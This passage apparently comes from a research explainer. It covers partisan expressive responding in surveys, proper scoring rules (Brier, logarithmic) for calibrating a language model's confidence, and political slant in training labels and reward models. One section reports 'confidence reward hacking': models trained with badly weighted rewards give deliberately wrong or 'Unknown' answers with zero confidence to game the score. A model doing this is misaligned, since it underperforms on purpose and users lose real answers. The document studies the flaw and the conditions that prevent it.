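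Bullock and Lenz review nine experiments that encouraged accuracy with payment or subtler means, such as asking people to answer correctly. In six of them, the partisan gap fell by at least half. They accept that much of the gap comes from something other than settled belief, but conclude that payment experiments cannot separate cheerleading (knowingly giving a wrong answer that favors one's party) from congenial inference (guessing in the party's favor when unsure), because payment should reduce both.

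In a study by Schaffner and Luks (2018) that Bullock and Lenz discuss, people compared photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations of Obama and Donald Trump and said which showed more people. The Obama crowd was far larger, but 15% of Trump voters gave the wrong answer, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. People could answer by looking at the photographs, without searching their memory, so the most natural explanation is cheerleading, which means knowingly giving a wrong answer to support one's side.

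Incentives can have less effect on answers about political rumours. Bullock and Lenz also describe an experiment in which Berinsky (2018) let some participants finish the survey five minutes early if they denied that Obama was a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42% said that he was, compared with 44% without the offer. Either most of the Republicans who said this believed it, or five minutes was too small a reward.

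If paid participants were guessing at the researchers' views, they would probably expect academics to favour liberal answers, so payment should reduce the partisan gap most when the correct answer favours Democrats. Bullock and Lenz report the opposite for the 2015 study, where payment reduced the gap by 12 percentage points when the correct answer favoured Republicans and by 7 points when it favoured Democrats. This evidence is useful but limited, because only seven questions had correct answers that clearly favoured either party.

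The last of the headline experiments addressed the same worry by replacing money with a short text about how much people value accuracy. Participants who read it accepted 44% of the true headlines that suited the other party, compared with 35% in the unpaid group and 49% in the paid group, so money is evidently not essential to the improvement. But the text also said they would receive feedback on their accuracy, which gave them a reason to think about what a fact-checker would say.

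Part of the gap comes from how surveys ask questions. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2023), in *A Measurement Gap*, compared several wordings of nine questions on subjects such as Obama's birthplace and global warming. With a typical commercial wording, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. Offering a "don't know" option and discouraging guessing reduced the difference to 21 points, without any payment for accuracy. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that people know less than polls suggest, and that many answers are partisan guesses.

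Later results depend heavily on the question. Around the 2024 presidential election, adding incentives to a survey of inflation expectations reduced the partisan gap by roughly 70%. In *Sincerely misled*, by contrast, participants judged true and false political messages they had never seen before, and 66% to 78% of the difference between liberals and conservatives remained even with strong payments. Expressive answering can explain less of that difference, because people can hardly be hiding the right answer to a claim they have just seen.

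Two news reports describe studies that also found real differences in belief or judgement. Dolan (2020), *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, covers research from the *American Journal of Political Science*. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* covers work by Matthew Graham of Temple University. Graham found that when Democrats and Republicans switched positions on the state of the economy after the 2024 election, the switch reflected differences in judgement, not exaggeration. Rating the economy leaves more room for judgement than giving an inflation figure, which may partly explain why the inflation survey's results were different.

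### From paid respondents to trained models

A person paid for accuracy may return to their old answer when the payment stops, whereas a trained model can keep giving the new answer to users who offer no reward, because training changes the model itself. The experiments on people are still useful for thinking about which errors a reward could remove from a model.

Suppose a model tells every user that California's wage rise did not reduce fast-food employment. Internally it gives a 70% probability that employment fell, but it has learned from raters to deny this. It resembles a Democrat who says that inflation rose under Reagan while believing that it fell. Rewarding the model for correct answers to many settled questions might teach it to report its internal estimates, and the habit might carry over to the California question.

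The other model internally assigns a low probability to a fall. It is more like Hill's participants before they received hints, and rewarding it for candour would change its answer little.

A model may also have little information either way and give whatever answer its training made most common, much as an unsure partisan gives the party's answer. In that case, a developer can reward the model for abstaining, just as people can be paid for answering "don't know."

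It is unclear which kind of error is more common in models. The economic lean that Lee and colleagues found in base models looks more like learned error. Bladon and Bent saw national loyalties emerge after post-training. These would resemble expressive answering if the finished model still contained the base model's neutral estimate, but post-training may have replaced that estimate.

Expressive answering also matters more in a chatbot than in a survey, because a chatbot's user has only the answer to act on. Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* discusses a hopeful reading of the research on people, in which partisans who knowingly misreport a fact can still act on what they really believe.

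In the headline experiment with two payments, people paid both for accuracy and for predicting their party's tastes were less accurate than those paid for accuracy alone. This suggests a further risk, that a model could be less accurate if developers reward it both for being correct and for pleasing raters, as they often do. For a model, the outcome would depend on how much weight the developer gave each reward and how often the two conflicted.

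The closest equivalent to paying a survey respondent is promising a model a reward for accuracy in the prompt, without changing its weights. If its answers became more accurate, the information must already have been in the weights, because the prompt added none. The dispute over paid respondents would then apply to the model too. The promise might lead it to report an estimate it already had, to reason for longer, or to imitate a fact-checker, and we could not tell which from the answers alone. If the answers stayed the same, the model might have learned the error, or the promise might have had no effect on it.

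## How does a scoring rule make a model's stated confidence honest?

Training a model only to answer correctly gives it no incentive to express doubt. Developers can add one by asking the model to state its confidence in each answer and basing part of the reward on a proper scoring rule. Several research groups have trained models this way on questions with recorded answers.

### Why rewarding correct answers teaches guessing

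The usual reward for factual and mathematical questions is 1 if the answer matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise, including for "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of correctly guessing the year of an obscure treaty, a guess earns 0.05 on average and abstaining earns nothing, so reinforcement learning strengthens the habit of guessing. The reward also does not depend on how sure the model sounds, so a lucky guess stated as certain fact earns as much as a well-founded answer.

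Accuracy rankings favour guessing in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One model answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The other got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The first model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. OpenAI argues that no model will reach 100% accuracy, because some questions are unanswerable, but that models can avoid false answers by abstaining.

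### Two proper scoring rules

Let q be the probability that a forecaster states for a claim. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who states 70% scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. The points in the earlier example about Californian job counts were 100 minus 100 times this score.

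Let p be the probability the forecaster actually holds. By the forecaster's own estimate, the average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Both sides multiply out to q² − 2pq + p. The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), because it does not contain q. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss whatever the forecaster believes.

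Honest reporting cannot remove the p(1 − p) part of the expected loss, which reflects the forecaster's uncertainty. This part is 0.21 for someone who is 70% sure and about 0.05 for someone who is 95% sure. Forecasters who know more therefore lose less, as long as their confidence is justified.

The loss under the logarithmic score is −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss is again lowest at q = p.

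The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. Stating 99% confidence in a false claim gives a loss of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 99.99%, the Brier loss barely changes, since it can never exceed 1, but the logarithmic loss doubles to 9.2. At 100%, the logarithmic loss is infinite.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

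A forecaster scores a claim that somebody else has chosen. A language model usually writes its own answer, so its training has to reward both a good answer and an honest confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the two rewards together. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives

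reward = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 if the answer matches the recorded one and 0 if it does not. The table shows what a model can expect if its answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Claiming certainty lowers the average reward from 0.49 to 0.40. Under the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average would have been 0.70 whatever confidence the model stated, even if it falsely claimed certainty.

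The combined reward also favours the answer the model considers most likely to be right. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². That average is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0.04 for one with a 20% chance. Since p² rises with p, the model never gains by choosing an answer it considers less likely.

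The model's stated confidence is the probability it assigns to the grader marking its answer correct. If the recorded answer is wrong, an accurate confidence is the probability that the model's answer will match that wrong answer.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with about seven billion weights. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

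They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A calibration error of 0.10 means stated confidence differed from accuracy by 10 percentage points on average. They also tested each model on datasets it had not been trained on, including trivia, science and common-sense questions.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
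|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

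On the subjects used in training, adding the Brier score to the correctness reward greatly improved calibration and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On other datasets, rewarding correctness alone left the models worse calibrated than before training. The combined reward roughly halved the calibration error measured before training, but stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, so its probabilities added up to more than 1.

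Some of the improvement might have come from asking the model to think about its uncertainty rather than from the reward. Damani and colleagues checked this by giving the same instructions to the model trained only for correctness. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score reached 0.09 even without analyzing its own answer. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement, although the analysis helped.

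A separate model can also learn to estimate how likely the answers are to be right. One such estimator had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, close to the results of the combined reward. But it requires running a second large model, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on unfamiliar data.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the comparison on more models and found a less favourable trade-off. An eight-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy on mathematics was 59.5% when trained only for correctness, but 52.1% with the Brier term added. Qwen2.5-7B lost about two points. The theorem about p² concerns the best possible policy, which limited training may not find.

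Their own method also asks the model how confident it is in the reasoning that led to its answer. If the answer is right, the model loses reward for any gap between its confidence in the reasoning and its confidence in the answer. If the answer is wrong, it loses reward for being confident in its reasoning. With Llama, this recovered some of the accuracy, bringing it to 56.7%, and lowered the calibration error on other datasets from 0.28 to 0.19. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error fell from 0.20 to 0.16.

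With the extra penalties, a model can earn the highest reward by understating its confidence. Suppose the penalties have the same weight as the Brier term and the model can choose both confidences freely. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the reward is highest at a stated confidence of about 58%. Smaller weights reduce this distortion. Lowering stated confidence can improve calibration in models that start out overconfident, as these did, but it would worsen calibration in a model that was already well calibrated.

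### When a wrong answer earns more

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward for a model that writes its own answers. The model could give an obviously wrong answer to every question, state a confidence of 0 and receive a perfect loss of 0. A serious answer with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected loss of 0.21, even if the model honestly stated 70% confidence.

Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this because the point for correctness is large enough relative to the Brier term. If a developer doubled the weight of the Brier term, the average reward for an honest answer would become p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On hard questions, "banana" would again be the better choice.

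With the logarithmic score, no fixed reward for correctness ensures that an honest answer always scores higher than a deliberately wrong one. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.50 minus an expected loss of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer, such as "banana", with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The honest answer scores higher only if its chance of being right exceeds about 65%.

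A larger bonus shrinks the range of questions affected but never eliminates it. With a bonus of 5 points, for example, an answer with a 0.5% chance of being right still earns slightly less than 0 on average. As p approaches 0, the expected logarithmic loss shrinks more slowly than p, so it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of p. The expected Brier loss, by contrast, is p(1 − p), which is never larger than p.

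Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and show that it occurs in real training. They used a range of rewards to train small models, including Qwen2.5 3B, which they trained on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. The table gives Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy by question difficulty.

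| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under the doubled Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The model had learned to give up on the questions it was least likely to get right, with answers such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. With the same reward, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty on a hard mathematics dataset, but barely fell on an easier one. A developer who tested only on the easier dataset would have missed the flaw.

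Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. As c rises, f must not fall and g must not rise. Their slopes must also satisfy c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0, so that a model whose true chance of being right is c gains nothing by moving its stated confidence slightly up or down. Finally, when confidence is near zero, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one, which makes a real attempt worthwhile.

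Many rewards satisfy these conditions. A logarithmic reward does if its weight is small enough and the developer limits stated confidence to between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%. In the HotpotQA experiment, a logarithmic reward with that weight produced about the same accuracy as rewarding correctness alone.

Safe rewards can still lead models to err in different directions. Some penalise a model more for being 20 points too confident than for being 20 points too cautious, and others do the opposite. A perfectly trained model would report its true chance of being correct under any strictly proper reward. Real models are imperfect, and those trained by Tan and colleagues usually erred in the direction their reward penalised less. Meeting the theoretical conditions also doesn't guarantee good results in practice. On the difficult mathematics dataset, one reward that met them all produced much lower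 accuracy than rewarding correctness alone. On that dataset's easy questions, accuracy was 33%, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded.

### Stating the penalty beside the question

A model can also express doubt by abstaining. Whether it should depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, which an ordinary test question does not specify. In the *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose "open rubric" questions, which state their scoring rule.

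In the scoring that Tan and colleagues describe, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 3 points at 75%. If the model has probability p of being correct, its average reward for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A model that is 70% sure should therefore answer when the penalty is 1 point, since it would earn 0.4 on average, and abstain when the penalty is 3 points, since it would average −0.2 by answering.

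Stating the rubric in the question lets one model serve different purposes. A user brainstorming ideas may accept a confidence threshold of 30%, while a journalist checking a statistic may want 95%. If the question omits the penalty, it doesn't indicate which threshold the grader will reward.

On the SimpleQA results above, a penalty of 1 point per error would give the guessing model −51 points per hundred questions and the more cautious model −4. This reverses their ranking, but the cautious model still scores less than a model that always abstains, because it was right on only 46% of the questions it answered and needed 50% to break even.

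Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers but not abstentions. One is AA-Omniscience, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its scale runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0.

Abstention scoring becomes a reward for stated confidence if the developer draws the threshold at random after the model states its confidence, and counts the model as answering only if its confidence is above the threshold. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over thresholds this way never rewards confidence hacking. If low thresholds are more common than high ones, in proportion to 1 − t, the average is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. For example, at a stated confidence of 70%, the threshold falls below the confidence 91% of the time, so a correct answer earns 0.91 on average. The crossover method that Hill used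 with paid participants relies on the same principle, because a random draw determines which bet the stated probability leads to.

Abstentions can slant a model's answers on contested questions. If a model abstains mostly on findings that are unwelcome to one side, the answers it does give will favour that side, even if every one of them is true. A tester should therefore compare abstention rates for claims that favour each side and have equally strong evidence.

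### Questions with several defensible answers

If a model gives a single answer with 40% confidence, the user doesn't know how the other 60% is divided among the alternatives. When asked how California's wage rise affected fast-food employment, a model would be more informative if it gave several possible answers and a probability for each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models to do this in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*.

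The model lists a fixed number of different answers, usually three, and gives a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score (squared error) of all the listed answers. For example, a model might list "fell by more than 2%", "fell by 2% or less" and "did not fall", with confidences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the recorded answer is "fell by more than 2%", the squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which average about 0.13, so the reward is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87.

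Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of question. In a medical dataset, each patient's symptoms were compatible with several diagnoses, and the model had to list three. It named an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient, compared with 0.65 for a model that was trained to give one answer and responded three times, often with the same diagnosis. Both models were very well calibrated, with an error of 0.01 or 0.02 for the leading answer. However, the three-answer model's leading answer was right less often, 43% of the time compared with 55%.

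On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, calibration became worse, with an error for the leading answer of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained to give a single answer. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. It should have left most of the probability for unlisted answers, and training did not correct this. This failure could matter for disputed questions, where a model might divide all its confidence among the familiar positions and leave none for the possibility that they are all wrong.

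What a confidence means depends on what the developer records as correct. In the HotpotQA questions only one answer counts as correct, so each confidence is the probability that its answer is the correct one. In the medical data several answers can be correct at once. If a developer applied the medical approach to California's wage rise and accepted both Dube's estimate and that of Clemens and colleagues, a model could get the best possible score by giving each a confidence of 100%. Its confidences would then predict which estimates the developer accepts, and the user couldn't use them to judge which is closer to the truth.

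### Calibrated overall, slanted on one topic

Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so it can hide a large error on a small topic. For example, a model might assign a probability of 70% to each of 1,000 claims. Most are about general knowledge, but each of the other 100 is a claim that a particular minimum-wage rise did not reduce employment.

| Topic | Claims | Stated probability | Claims that are true | Share that are true |
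|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 900 | 70% | 660 | 73.3% |
| Minimum wages | 100 | 70% | 40 | 40.0% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 70.0% |

The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But it overstates the case that minimum wages are harmless by 30 percentage points, and an error of only 3.3 points in the opposite direction on the other claims hides this. Everyone who asks about minimum wages would get the slanted estimate, and the good overall result might lead them to trust it.

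The Brier score gives the model only a weak incentive to correct the error. Stating 70% for every claim produces an average loss of 0.210. Stating 73.3% for general knowledge and 40% for minimum wages would lower it to 0.200. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards the model for using the topic as information, as long as the training data include the topic with correct labels. But the gain is only 0.01 per claim on average, and training may produce larger gains elsewhere instead. If the training data contain no questions about minimum wages, the correction depends on whether calibration learned on other subjects transfers.

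In real results, calibration also varies by subject. Lee and Lee report an average calibration error of 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B on datasets outside its training, with 0.14 on complex reasoning and 0.19 on factual questions. None of the four training studies measured calibration on politically contested questions, where a lean like the one Lee, Yun and colleagues found in economic predictions could remain.

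Separating the topics may not be enough, because errors can also cancel within a topic. Suppose a model gives 70% to 50 claims that minimum wages do little harm and to 50 claims that they do serious harm. If half of the first group and 90% of the second are true, the model looks perfectly calibrated on the topic, even though its confidence is 20 points too high for the first group and 20 points too low for the second. A tester therefore needs to group claims by the side they favour as well as by topic.

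Each group also has to be large, because if 40 out of 100 claims are true, chance alone makes the underlying share uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points in either direction. With only ten claims, the uncertainty is about 30 points, as large as the slant in the table.

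## What happens when the labels themselves are slanted or disputed?

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for predicting the recorded answer. On a settled question the recorded answer is usually the truth, but on a disputed one it may only be what the labellers believed. If the labellers lean one way, a model trained on their labels scores highest by leaning the same way.

### Predicting the labellers instead of the facts

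Suppose a developer collects 1,000 claims that various economic policies did no harm, and 300 of them are true. The labellers sympathise with the policies. They mark 285 of the 300 true claims as true, but also 315 of the 700 false ones. The dataset then labels 600 claims as true, twice the real number.

Suppose 30% of the claims in a training set are true, but labellers accept 60% of all the claims, including 45% of the false ones. A model that cannot tell the claims apart does best by giving each a probability of 60%. Its average Brier loss is then 0.24, compared with 0.33 if it stated the correct 30%, so training would push it away from the right answer. Even a model that could recognise every false claim would minimise its loss by giving those claims a probability of 45%.

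More labels from the same people would not correct the slant. A calibration test that used those labels would not reveal it either, because the model would look perfectly calibrated if it gave a probability of 60% and far too cautious if it gave 30%.

In practice it is hard to know whether labels are slanted. In the economics test by Lee and colleagues, the labels came from published papers. Of the labels that matched one side's expectation, 57.7% matched the interventionist side's. Of the models' predictions that matched one side's expectation, 59.5% matched the interventionist side's. These similar percentages could mean that the models learned how often interventionist expectations are correct, or, if journals prefer to publish interventionist results, that the models learned that preference.

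### A political lean from apolitical labels

A reward model can acquire a political lean from labels that have almost nothing to do with politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on four datasets to score true answers higher than the false answers paired with them. TruthfulQA contains questions on many subjects, written to draw false answers from language models. FEVER covers facts about people, places and other entities from Wikipedia, and SciQ covers school science. The fourth contains 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study.

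They started from three base models in the open Pythia family, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights. None had been through preference training, so raters' tastes could not have shaped them. After training, the researchers had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. One pair contrasted the claim that clean energy would create jobs with the claim that subsidies for it would waste taxpayers' money.

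The models gave the left-leaning statements higher rewards on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. Larger models usually leaned further left. Fulay and colleagues also tested three public reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. All three leaned left, and the largest leaned most, though the models also differed in training data and method.

The lean varied a good deal by topic. In a regression across all the truth-trained models, the left-leaning statement scored about 0.23 points higher on labour unions, 0.11 on renewable energy and 0.01 on the minimum wage. The right-leaning statement scored 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxation. These points have no fixed meaning, so they are useful only for comparing topics.

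A higher reward for the left-leaning statement is not necessarily an error. Many of the pairs concern values, such as whether abortion should be legal, and no fact settles which statement deserves the higher score. The study also examines only the reward models, so it does not show how far a language model trained with them would lean.

### Where the lean might come from

Slanted answers to political questions in the datasets are an unlikely cause of the political lean, because it appeared even after Fulay and colleagues removed the political examples before training. They found these examples with a keyword search and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset touched on politics. Some of the examples were both accurate and politically charged, such as a SciQ question whose answer attributes recent global warming to human actions.

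Wording could also explain the lean. If false answers contain more negations than true ones, and right-leaning statements also contain more negations, a reward model could mark down both because of the negations. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only runs of up to three words. On the generated facts and falsehoods, it leaned similarly to the larger models, so wording may well explain the result for that dataset. The other three datasets showed no clear relationship. However, such a simple model would miss subtler differences in tone.

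Left-leaning statements might also agree with established facts more often, in which case some of the lean would be justified. Fulay and colleagues did not test this and leave the source of the lean open. Their results by topic give the idea only weak support. If it were right, we would expect a large gap on climate change, where the scientific consensus is strong, but the gap there was about 0.07 points, less than a third of the gap on labour unions.

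The lean may also have been in the base models already. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces it to them, and Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in pretraining collections. If those documents present left-leaning positions the same way they present reliable facts, training a model to favour facts could lead it to favour those positions too. In that case, a developer who rewarded accuracy only on settled questions, using correct labels, could still shift the model's answers on contested ones.

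Later studies have found left-wing leanings in other settings, mostly by asking models for opinions. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models with German political parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice questionnaire, and found that the larger models leaned most strongly towards left-wing parties. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models also leaned further left on the Political Compass questionnaire, across 14 languages. Neither questionnaire has correct answers, so these results provide little evidence about accuracy.

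In *Directional Hallucinations* (2026), four models answered questions about news articles, and a classifier sorted their hallucinated sentences by political leaning. It classed 64% to 70% of them as left-leaning, and 60% to 66% even when the articles were right-leaning. But a classifier that tends to call neutral sentences left-leaning would produce the same pattern, so slanted labels can distort the measurement of slant as well as the training.

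The title of *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the strongest claim. Lee and colleagues' results count against it, at least in economics, because two recent Claude models did slightly better on findings that matched free-market expectations. The average gap in favour of interventionist findings also varied by topic, from 20 percentage points in healthcare to 1 point in trade.

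### Correcting the score for known errors

If a developer knows how often the labellers are wrong, the scoring rule can be adjusted to compensate. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give a formula that works with any proper scoring rule. Let m be the share of true claims that the labellers mark false, and w the share of false claims that they mark true. Let L₁ be the loss the model's stated probability would earn if the claim were true, and L₀ the loss if it were false. The corrected loss is

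if the label is "true": [(1 − w)L₁ − mL₀] / (1 − m − w)

if the label is "false": [(1 − m)L₀ − wL₁] / (1 − m − w)

In the example above, the labellers miss 5% of the true claims and accept 45% of the false ones, so m is 0.05, w is 0.45 and the divisor is 0.5. The table compares the average ordinary Brier loss with the average corrected one, using the labels as recorded, 60% "true" and 40% "false".

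| Score | Stated probability | Loss if marked true | Loss if marked false | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Corrected | 30% | 0.53 | −0.27 | 0.21 |
| Corrected | 60% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

With the correction, the model does better by stating the true 30%, even though the labels have not changed. The formula works because the labellers' mistakes cancel out on average. When a claim is true, the labellers mark it true 95% of the time and false 5% of the time. If the model gives that claim 30%, its corrected loss is 0.53 in the first case and −0.27 in the second. The average is 0.49, which is the loss the model would get from a correct label. The same calculation for a false claim gives 0.09.

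The drawback is noisier training. The two possible losses at 30% are now 0.80 apart instead of 0.40, which makes the variance four times as large. As m + w approaches 1, the labels carry less information and the noise grows without limit.

### Why a political slant defeats the correction

The formula assumes that, among claims that are equally true or false, the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to anything the model can detect. A political slant violates this assumption because the mistakes then depend on which side a claim favours, which the model can usually detect.

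Suppose half of the 1,000 claims favour side A and half favour side B, and 30% of each half are true. The labellers accept 60% of the false claims that favour A but 30% of those that favour B. They still reject 5% of the true claims on each side. Overall, they accept 45% of false claims, as before, and the developer knows only this average.

| | Claims favouring A | Claims favouring B |
|---|---|---|
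| Actually true | 30% | 30% |
| Marked true | 70.5% | 49.5% |
| Best-paid answer without correction | 70.5% | 49.5% |
| Best-paid answer with the average correction | 51% | 9% |

The corrected answers average 30%, which is right, but the gap between the two sides has doubled from 21 percentage points to 42. The correction removes the labellers' general leniency, but it also divides by 0.5, which magnifies their favouritism. A developer who checked only the overall average would conclude that the correction had worked.

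Using a separate error rate for each side would fix this and bring both answers back to 30%. But to measure those rates, the developer needs a sample of claims on each side whose truth is already known. The sample can come from settled claims, but labellers who judge old election results fairly may be less fair about the minimum wage. Measuring the error rate on the disputed claims themselves would require already knowing the answers that the labels were meant to provide.

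Liu and colleagues also show how to estimate the error rates without known answers. The developer counts how often one randomly chosen participant calls a claim true, how often two both do, and how often three all do, then solves three equations for the two error rates and the share of claims that are true. She must also know whether that share is above or below half. In tests on 14 sets of real human forecasts, this method assessed forecasters' accuracy better than other methods that do not use the outcomes.

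The estimate assumes that participants make mistakes independently. If labellers share a slant so completely that they always agree, the equations have only two solutions: either the labellers are never wrong or they are always wrong. In the example, a developer who correctly specified that fewer than half of the claims were true would get the second solution and reverse every label. Real labellers disagree more than that, but any mistakes they share still count as evidence of accuracy.

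### Other sources of labels

A developer could avoid relying on labellers' opinions by training a model on questions that resolve later, such as how many fast-food jobs California will have next year, or whether other researchers will reproduce a published finding (an example from Liu and colleagues). But forecasts rarely settle disputes about causes. Dube uses the same official data as Clemens and colleagues, so a model could predict every future count correctly without learning which of them is right. Whoever picks the questions can also introduce a slant, for instance by asking mostly about policies that one side expects to fail.

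Expert panels can answer causal questions, and the share of experts who agree with a claim is a more informative label than a single yes or no. A model trained on such labels learns to predict the panel's answers, including any lean the profession shares. Experts may be more reliable at the narrower task of marking which side a finding favours, since they can judge who would welcome a claim without knowing whether it is true. In the study by Lee and colleagues, language models classified what each side would expect, and two economics professors who reviewed 126 of these classifications accepted 94% and 98% of them. A developer needs such classifications to compare a model's errors on claims that favour each side.

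Paying raters for accuracy is circular, because the developer has to know the answer to decide whom to pay. One way around this is to mix settled questions in with the disputed ones and base payment only on the settled ones, without telling raters which those are. In the survey experiments described earlier, payment roughly halved the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers but did not reliably make those answers more accurate, which suggests that this approach may help only modestly.

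A developer could instead accept a label only if raters from opposing camps agree on it. This would screen out many falsehoods that only one side believes, but also many truths that one side finds inconvenient. In the headline experiments, even participants who earned money for accuracy accepted only about half of the true headlines that suited the other party. A rule that required one rater from each party to accept a headline would have rejected about half of them. The remaining labels would mostly cover matters on which the parties already agree.

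Raters may also have trouble judging accuracy separately from whether they like an answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they approved of an AI model's answer and whether it was fair, unbiased and inclusive of their views. The ratings were correlated. Stray and colleagues note that earlier studies of news credibility found the same for perceived accuracy, fairness and honesty. A developer who asks raters whether an answer is accurate may therefore get much the same labels as one who asks whether they approve of it.

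### Accuracy and even-handedness

For questions of value, approval from both sides can be a sensible goal in itself. Stray and colleagues define a politically neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally, and that no other answer could improve on for one side without lowering the other's approval. They tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues, including abortion and gun control, with 7,434 participants and 1,600 answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts.

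Answers that gave each side one short paragraph, then acknowledged reasonable disagreement, met this standard most often. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5%. People approved of them less than they approved of answers that took their own side, but by less than 10%. The ordinary answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from liberals, but Grok's did not.

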